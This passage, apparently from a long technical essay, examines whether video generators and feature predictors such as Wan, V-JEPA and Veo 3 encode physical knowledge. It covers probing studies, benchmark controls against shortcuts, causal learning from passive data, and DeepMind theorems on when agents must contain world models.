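This reversal is approximate because an exact one would need the velocity at the earlier point, which is still unknown. If v equals Z, for example, a forward step of 0.1 takes 1 to 1.1, and the reverse step takes 1.1 to 0.99, an error of 0.01. With a step of 0.01, the error is 0.0001. Covering the same distance takes ten times as many of these smaller steps, but the total error is still about ten times smaller.

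The researchers ran each clip backwards in 100 steps and recorded the activity of every block (the units that a network applies in sequence). They averaged each block's activity over the whole clip and trained a linear probe on it to label the clip possible or impossible. They used 60 per cent of the data to train the probes and the rest to test them.

Probes on Wan labelled 81.27 per cent of individual clips correctly when the clips were halfway between noise and video. This figure is an average over Wan's blocks and over IntPhys and InfLevel. Similar probes on the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2 scored 71.36 per cent. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The researchers concluded that the generator itself constructs the physical signal as it removes noise.

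Wan's lead over V-JEPA 2 depends on the test. Averaging over all blocks lowers the score of a network that concentrates physical information in a few of them. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras, every model scored between about 55 and 68 per cent, and the generators did about as well as the feature predictors.

For videos from the simulator of Kang and colleagues, linear readouts from all three generators also recovered a falling ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting speed with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99. The networks therefore encode more than a yes-or-no judgement. But the input showed the whole fall, so a network could encode the speed without being able to predict how gravity would change it.

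### What the compressed video already contained

The claim that the signal is absent from the input conflicts with a mathematical limit. A block's activity can't contain information about the clip that the compressed video lacks, because reverse sampling adds no new randomness and the activity depends only on the compressed video and any text prompt. Ghorbani (2026) makes this argument in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* and then shows that a simple calculation recovers part of the signal from the input.

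A linear probe can miss physical information that a model contains. Suppose each scene has four versions, where x is 1 if an object is present at the start and 0 if not, and y is the same for the end. In the possible versions, the object is there throughout (1, 1) or never there (0, 0). In the impossible ones, it vanishes (1, 0) or appears from nowhere (0, 1). A linear probe scores each version as ax + by, so the possible versions score a + b and 0, and the impossible ones score a and b. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of a and b can put both possible versions above both impossible ones. But the size of the change, |x − y|, is 0 for both possible versions and 1 for both impossible ones.

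Ghorbani tried this kind of measure on the IntPhys clips compressed by Wan's encoder. Linear readouts of the compressed values all scored between 50 and 55 per cent on pairs, even when they kept the timing of events. Ghorbani then divided the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and took the absolute change from frame to frame in each cell. A linear readout of those changes scored 77.9 per cent on pairs, or 79.6 per cent when combined with the original values. With shuffled labels, the combined readout averaged 49.9 per cent.

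This refutes the claim that the input contains no signal, but it doesn't show that the generator adds nothing useful. The combined readout labelled only 62.1 per cent of individual clips correctly, well below Wan's 81.27 per cent, although Wan's figure also includes InfLevel. So the generator may well make the information much easier to read. The result also shows that a probe can do fairly well on IntPhys from the pattern of local changes, which isn't the same as representing that objects persist. Their size alone isn't enough, since the largest change in a clip separated the pairs no better than guessing.

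### Adding noise to one block at a time

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* also tests which blocks affect the generated video. The researchers regenerated plausible clips while adding noise to one block's output at every step, scaled to that block's normal activity. They then ran the new video backwards, applied the trained probes and measured how much the probes' estimate of implausibility increased.

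In Wan, which has 30 blocks, damaging the early blocks had the largest effect, peaking around blocks 3 to 5. Plausibility was easiest to read later, at block 22. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first few blocks, while LTX was sensitive in both its first and last blocks. The researchers infer that the networks establish physical structure early and that it becomes readable only later.

There is a simpler explanation for the early peak. Every later block works on the output of the early blocks, so noise added to those can spoil the whole picture, including its physics. The same probes also scored the damaged videos, and they may respond to distortions unrelated to physics. A more specific test would remove only the signal that the probe reads and check whether objects in the video begin to vanish or pass through one another. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes its own causal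 evidence as partial.

### Pairs that block surface cues

A model may be able to answer a benchmark's questions using features of the clips that have nothing to do with physics. Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, designed about 55,000 multiple-choice questions to prevent this. Each clip is paired with a very similar one that has the same question but the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both clips, as with the scenes of Luo and colleagues.

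An answer based on the room, a ball's colour or the wording of the question would be the same for both clips, so it would score nothing. Guessing scores 25 per cent. People scored 92.9 per cent, while the best openly available video-language model scored 40.2 per cent.

Pairing the clips doesn't rule out shortcuts that rely on a consistent difference between the two. In IntPhys, for example, a trained probe can use the pattern of local changes that Ghorbani measured.

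In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used 4,943 of the pairs to compare networks trained in different ways. They kept only questions about whether an event was plausible and trained probes to answer from the video alone. These pairs all came from IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel, the benchmarks Garrido and colleagues had used.

Their second test was IntPhys 2, in which each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose the top two clips and only one is right, so guessing would get 16.7 per cent of scenes correct on average.

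Punzo and colleagues used three kinds of probe. A linear probe and a small neural network (MLP) received features averaged over the clip. A stronger attentive probe received separate features from each part of the clip and could combine them across time. The table gives the best score for each probe, in per cent.

| Network | Training task | Pairs: linear | Pairs: MLP | Pairs: attentive | IntPhys 2: linear | IntPhys 2: MLP | IntPhys 2: attentive |
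|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predict features | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 |
| VideoMAE | Fill in pixels | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | Fill in pixels | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video | Generate video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 |

On the pairs, linear probes recovered only part of the information, and stronger probes recovered far more from every network. The ranking also changed with the probe, as LTX had the highest linear score and the lowest attentive one. A claim that one kind of training encodes more physics than another therefore has to specify the probe. Small differences on IntPhys 2 mean little, since the test set has 51 scenes, each worth about two points.

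VideoMAE-v2 is the clearest link to the earlier work. Its surprise at impossible clips, measured by its pixel errors, was barely more informative than an untrained network's, yet an attentive probe solved 89.9 per cent of pairs from the same benchmarks. The network evidently contained information that its pixel errors didn't reveal. But unlike the surprise test, the probe used labels, from 2,965 pairs, so it could also learn cues specific to these benchmarks.

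### What a high probe score can mean

A probe score measures how well a particular readout recovers the answer from a network's activity. The table lists other explanations for a high score and a control for each.

| Possible explanation | Control | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark favours the right answer for any network | Test untrained networks | Garrido and colleagues, for surprise |
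| A single frame is enough | Repeat one frame for the whole clip | Punzo and colleagues |
| The order of events doesn't matter | Shuffle the frames | Punzo and colleagues |
| The probe would score as well with meaningless labels | Train the probe on random labels | Punzo and colleagues; Ghorbani, for the compressed video |
| A strong probe works out the answer itself | Train the same probe on an untrained network | None of these studies |
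| The input already gives the answer | Try nonlinear readouts of the input | Ghorbani |
| The network doesn't use the information | Remove it and check the output | None; *The Invisible Hand of Physics* disturbed whole blocks |

Wu and colleagues report that newer projects use single-frame and shuffled-order tests to remove questions that can be answered without the video or its order. Punzo and colleagues found that repeating one frame throughout each clip cut V-JEPA's attentive-probe score on the pairs from 95 to 11 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and the result was probably lower because the probe gave both still clips in a pair the same answer. The probe therefore wasn't relying on a single frame, but a probe trained on still pictures might find more information in them.

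Shuffling had a smaller effect. V-JEPA still solved 72 per cent of pairs and V-JEPA 2.1 solved 81 per cent, while LTX fell to 35 per cent. Solving a pair without the right frame order isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a cube that is red in some frames and blue in others has changed colour whichever frames come first. A violation of inertia, such as a ball that suddenly reverses, should depend much more on order. The probes also weren't trained on shuffled clips, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input.

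Training on random labels lowered the attentive probe's scores on the pairs to between 9 and 17 per cent. Punzo and colleagues take this as evidence that the main results don't come from the probe's capacity alone. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because random labels contain no rule that a probe could apply to new clips. Any probe should therefore fail, even one strong enough to work out plausibility from raw features. Training the attentive probe on features from an untrained network would show how much of its performance comes from the probe itself.

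Both probing studies also trained and tested their probes on the same kinds of violation, so the probes may have relied on cues specific to one kind of scene. This would be much less likely if a probe trained only on vanishing objects could also recognize objects that pass through walls.

Even a signal that passes all these controls may not affect the network's output. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues report that video-language models sometimes encode a visual signal but override it with prior expectations. The inductive bias probe from the orbit experiments comes closer to testing whether a network uses a signal, because it checks how the network generalizes when it learns a new task. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reads its signals from benchmark clips, so it shows that a generator's activity differs between possible and impossible events. It doesn't test whether the generator would correctly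 continue one of those scenes from its opening.

Ghorbani made a more direct comparison with models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human figure. At each denoising step, such a model estimates the finished motion from its internal activity. Ghorbani tested whether that activity predicts the final motion better than the estimate does. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on one model's layers predicted the figure's balance with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for balance calculated directly from the estimate. This gap was not evidence of hidden knowledge, because a readout of the estimate tuned as carefully as the probe reached 0.89, and adding the layer's activity did not improve it.

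The one clear exception was how fast a jumping figure would fall. Adding the layer's activity raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 early on, but the gain had almost gone by 60 per cent of the way through. The model's most common physical fault, figures that float above the ground, was usually visible in the estimate too. When the estimate showed floating a fifth of the way through, the finished motion also floated in 80 per cent of cases. Ghorbani proposes making the same comparison for a video generator, using the fall of a tracked object.

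## Whether prediction alone forces a model to represent the world

Some researchers argue that any good enough predictor must contain physical knowledge, because nothing else could produce accurate forecasts. As Motamed and colleagues summarize the argument, a model can't predict the next frame unless it has learned how objects move, that they fall down and not up, and that juice poured into water colours it.

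OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) argued that the video generator Sora had learned to simulate some aspects of the physical world. Sora had no built-in notion of objects or three-dimensional space, yet people in its videos often persisted while hidden from view, and a bitten burger could keep its bite marks. OpenAI called such abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that larger video models were a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. It also admitted that Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong.

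Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) make a more recent case in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, using Google DeepMind's Veo 3. They compare video generators to language models, which acquired many abilities from training to continue text. Given a picture and an instruction, Veo 3 could outline objects, solve mazes and show effects such as buoyancy and air resistance, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. It solved 78 per cent of small mazes within ten attempts, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14 per cent.

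This is real progress, but it is better evidence of ability than of reliability. If the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, 78 per cent within ten attempts would mean about 14 per cent per attempt. The physics examples are weaker evidence. Wiedemer and colleagues made 12 videos for each and took any success as a sign that Veo 3 has the ability. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether an object floats, a generator that produced either outcome at random would almost always be right at least once in 12 tries.

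### The hidden premise

The argument is that the future depends on the state and the dynamics, and training lowers the forecast error, so a model with a low enough error must represent both. This follows only if no simpler rule forecasts equally well on the training data.

A little arithmetic shows when a cheaper rule wins. Suppose a shortcut relies on a cue that fails in a fraction ε of the training clips, and each failure adds c to the loss. A network that has learned the true rule only roughly pays a small penalty η on every clip. The shortcut has the lower average loss whenever

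εc < η

If the cue fails in one of every 1,000 clips and each failure adds a loss of 5, the shortcut has an average loss of 0.005 per clip. A rough version of the true rule with an average loss of 0.01 per clip does worse.

A larger model with more data may learn the true rule more precisely, which lowers η. If the cue fails even occasionally, the true rule can eventually predict better than the shortcut. But if the cue never fails in training, ε is zero, and more data of the same kind doesn't penalise the shortcut. This was the case with the red and blue balls, whose colour always matched their speed in training. The earthquake lamp was close to the opposite case, because few simple rules could predict its irregular shaking.

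Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a network that learned more than surface patterns although it was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the edited position, even for positions outside the training distribution. A legal move can depend on pieces all over the board, which probably makes simple cues unreliable. Even so, the Othello transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested tracked the board only imperfectly.

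### Causes and correlates in passive data

Another objection is that watching doesn't reveal what causes what. Suppose a camera films two warning lamps, A and B. Each is on half the time, and they match 90 per cent of the time. Lamp A might control B, B might control A, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements can produce the same film, so a model that predicts B from A does equally well in each. But if someone forces A on, B will be on 90 per cent of the time in the first arrangement and 50 per cent in the other two.

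The order of events in a video rules out some causal explanations, because effects don't come before causes, but two events may still share a hidden cause. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure precedes both, so pushing the needle down won't bring rain.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data isn't always purely observational. A scientific paper reports the results of experiments, and those results are still experimental for someone who only reads about them. Similarly, video of people pushing, dropping and breaking things shows the effects of their interventions.

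One experiment used an artificial system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned only by imitating records of the expert. D never influenced E in those records, even indirectly, but it was the main influence on E in the tests, where the network ran its own experiments. The network discovered the new link and used it to achieve nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations.

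This result shows that passive training can teach a model something about causes. But the network had learned a strategy for finding causes by experimenting, and it still had to experiment during the test. A video generator that continues a few opening frames cannot do this. The demonstrations were also unusually informative because the expert changed every variable systematically. A driver who brakes for a hazard is also intervening, but the effects of braking are hard to separate from those of the hazard.

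Explanations can sometimes supply information that the data lack. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so any of the three properties could be used to predict the reward. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when the properties later conflicted. Captions might help a video generator in the same way, but only if they explain why something happened as well as describing the scene.

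### Pixels or features

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the 2015 study that traced blurred video to averaging, regards pixel prediction as a false problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese version of a keynote he gave in 2026. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether someone walks in, which the current frame doesn't show. Meta, his former employer, argued that generative methods may focus too much on irrelevant details because they try to fill in every missing detail of an unpredictable world.

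A model of limited size can neglect an object that matters for a task because the object contributes little to its prediction loss. Suppose swaying leaves contribute 100 units to the loss and a rolling ball contributes 1. Learning the typical look of moving leaves might reduce the loss by 10 units, while a perfect forecast of the ball can reduce it by only 1. Training will favour the leaves, even if a robot needs to know about the ball.

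LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. JEPA models such as V-JEPA predict features that can omit details such as leaves. LeCun has a commercial stake in this approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his start-up AMI. OpenAI and Google have a similar interest in defending the video generators they develop.

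Defenders of generators can reply that the objection applies to an older kind of model. OpenAI explains that Sora works on compressed video instead of raw pixels, and a diffusion model can produce one possible future instead of an average of all of them. This answers the complaint about blur better than the one about wasted capacity, since the compressed video must still contain enough detail to redraw the leaves. A stronger reply is that generators keep improving and probes find physical information inside them, though how they compare with V-JEPA depends on the probe and the benchmark.

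Predicting features still relies on the hidden premise. If colour predicts speed in the training videos, colour is a useful feature, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. The objection about causes also applies to a JEPA that trains on passive video. LeCun doesn't reject learning by watching, and points out in the keynote that infants learn a lot in their first three months, when they can hardly affect the world.

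### What the theorems prove

Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that certain capable agents must have learned a world model. The theorems require conditions much stronger than low error on familiar data.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of an environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Someone may first change the environment with a local intervention, which alters a variable without regard to the others, for example by keeping lamp A on. The agent is told about the change but can't practise in the changed environment. Its regret is the best possible expected score minus its own expected score.

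By the theorem, if an agent has low regret under every local intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also excludes a few finely tuned environments.

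In the lamp example, an agent's decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent bets on whether B is on after someone has forced A on. With probability q, someone also forces B off. If A controls B, then B is on with probability 0.9(1 − q), and a perfect agent switches its bet to "off" when this falls below one half, at q ≈ 0.44. If A doesn't control B, the agent should bet "off" as soon as q is above zero. The switching point therefore reveals the effect of A on B, which can't be determined from the film alone.

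Forecasting fits this set-up because a forecast normally doesn't change what it predicts. The theorem would therefore apply to a predictor that stayed accurate under every local intervention, but a test on familiar data covers only the case with no intervention. The result even counts against relying on prediction alone, because when the training data fit several causal models, no training method can guarantee low regret under every change without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt therefore warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make one learnable from the data.

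*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and every state is reachable from every other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

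Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the limit is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the condition and still have a poor model of rare events.

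In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals, and its choice indicates which one is more likely to succeed. For example, the agent might try an action 50 times, with the goal of getting a certain outcome either more than k times or at most k times. If, as k increases, it switches from the "more than k" goal to the "at most k" goal at about k = 30, the outcome's probability is close to 0.6.

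In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This theorem doesn't cover a video predictor, which has no goals and chooses no actions. A predictor's training error is an average over recorded situations, so it can be low even if the predictor is wrong about the effects of actions nobody took. Video also shows only part of the state, while the theorem assumes the agent sees the full state. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn.

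The paper also proves that an agent whose goals all depend on its next action needs no world model. It only has to know which action is best, not how likely each outcome is. This doesn't prove that next-frame predictors lack world models, because a predictor outputs a forecast, not just a choice of action. A predictor that gave the right probabilities for every state and action would be a world model by the paper's definition, but a good score on recorded data doesn't show that a predictor does this.

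People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 to argue that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. According to both papers, this reads too much into the theorem. Its "model" can be a trivial rule that prescribes the same action in every state.

### Remedies and the premises they change

雷峰网 describes four competing routes to world models: video generation, built-in three-dimensional geometry, physics simulators and JEPA. The table compares five remedies by what each changes in the argument that prediction alone forces a model to represent the world.

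| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence from the cases | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied data | The misleading cue fails more often, so ε rises | More combinations of objects made videos of new scenes more plausible | The data must separate the right cues |
| Recorded actions | The model can link outcomes to what someone did | Altered robot demonstrations helped, while released driving models mostly ignored the plan | The history may already reveal the action |
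| Feature prediction | Unpredictable details count less in the loss | V-JEPA noticed more impossible events than a pixel-filling network | False but predictable cues remain |
| Built-in physics | The true rule becomes easier to learn, so η falls | A two-position context led a network to represent gravitational force | Someone must know part of the law |
| Separate simulator | The predictor no longer has to learn the dynamics | A language model that measured pictures and ran a simulator got nearly all the tipping-point scenes right | The system must still read the state correctly |

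The right remedy depends on the fault. Adding action labels to ordinary driving logs does little if past motion already predicts the action. Including different actions taken from the same starting point would help more. The equivalent for the coloured balls is to show each speed in every colour. Predicting features would not help with either problem unless the data also changed.

Built-in physics and separate simulators work best where people already know the laws, as with gravity or rigid objects. They help less with cloth, crowds or other drivers, for which nobody has a short and accurate rule. Even an accurate simulator can make wrong predictions if it starts from the wrong state.

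Developers can also combine remedies. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a JEPA that learns to predict features and choose actions in a single training process. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on contact-heavy tasks and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on long tasks, and it planned 32 times faster. Earlier planning JEPAs already predicted features and generally used actions, so the comparison doesn't show that either ingredient caused the gain. It is better evidence for training the parts together. Success at a task also doesn't show that the forecasts are right for actions the robot would never choose, which would need a separate test.
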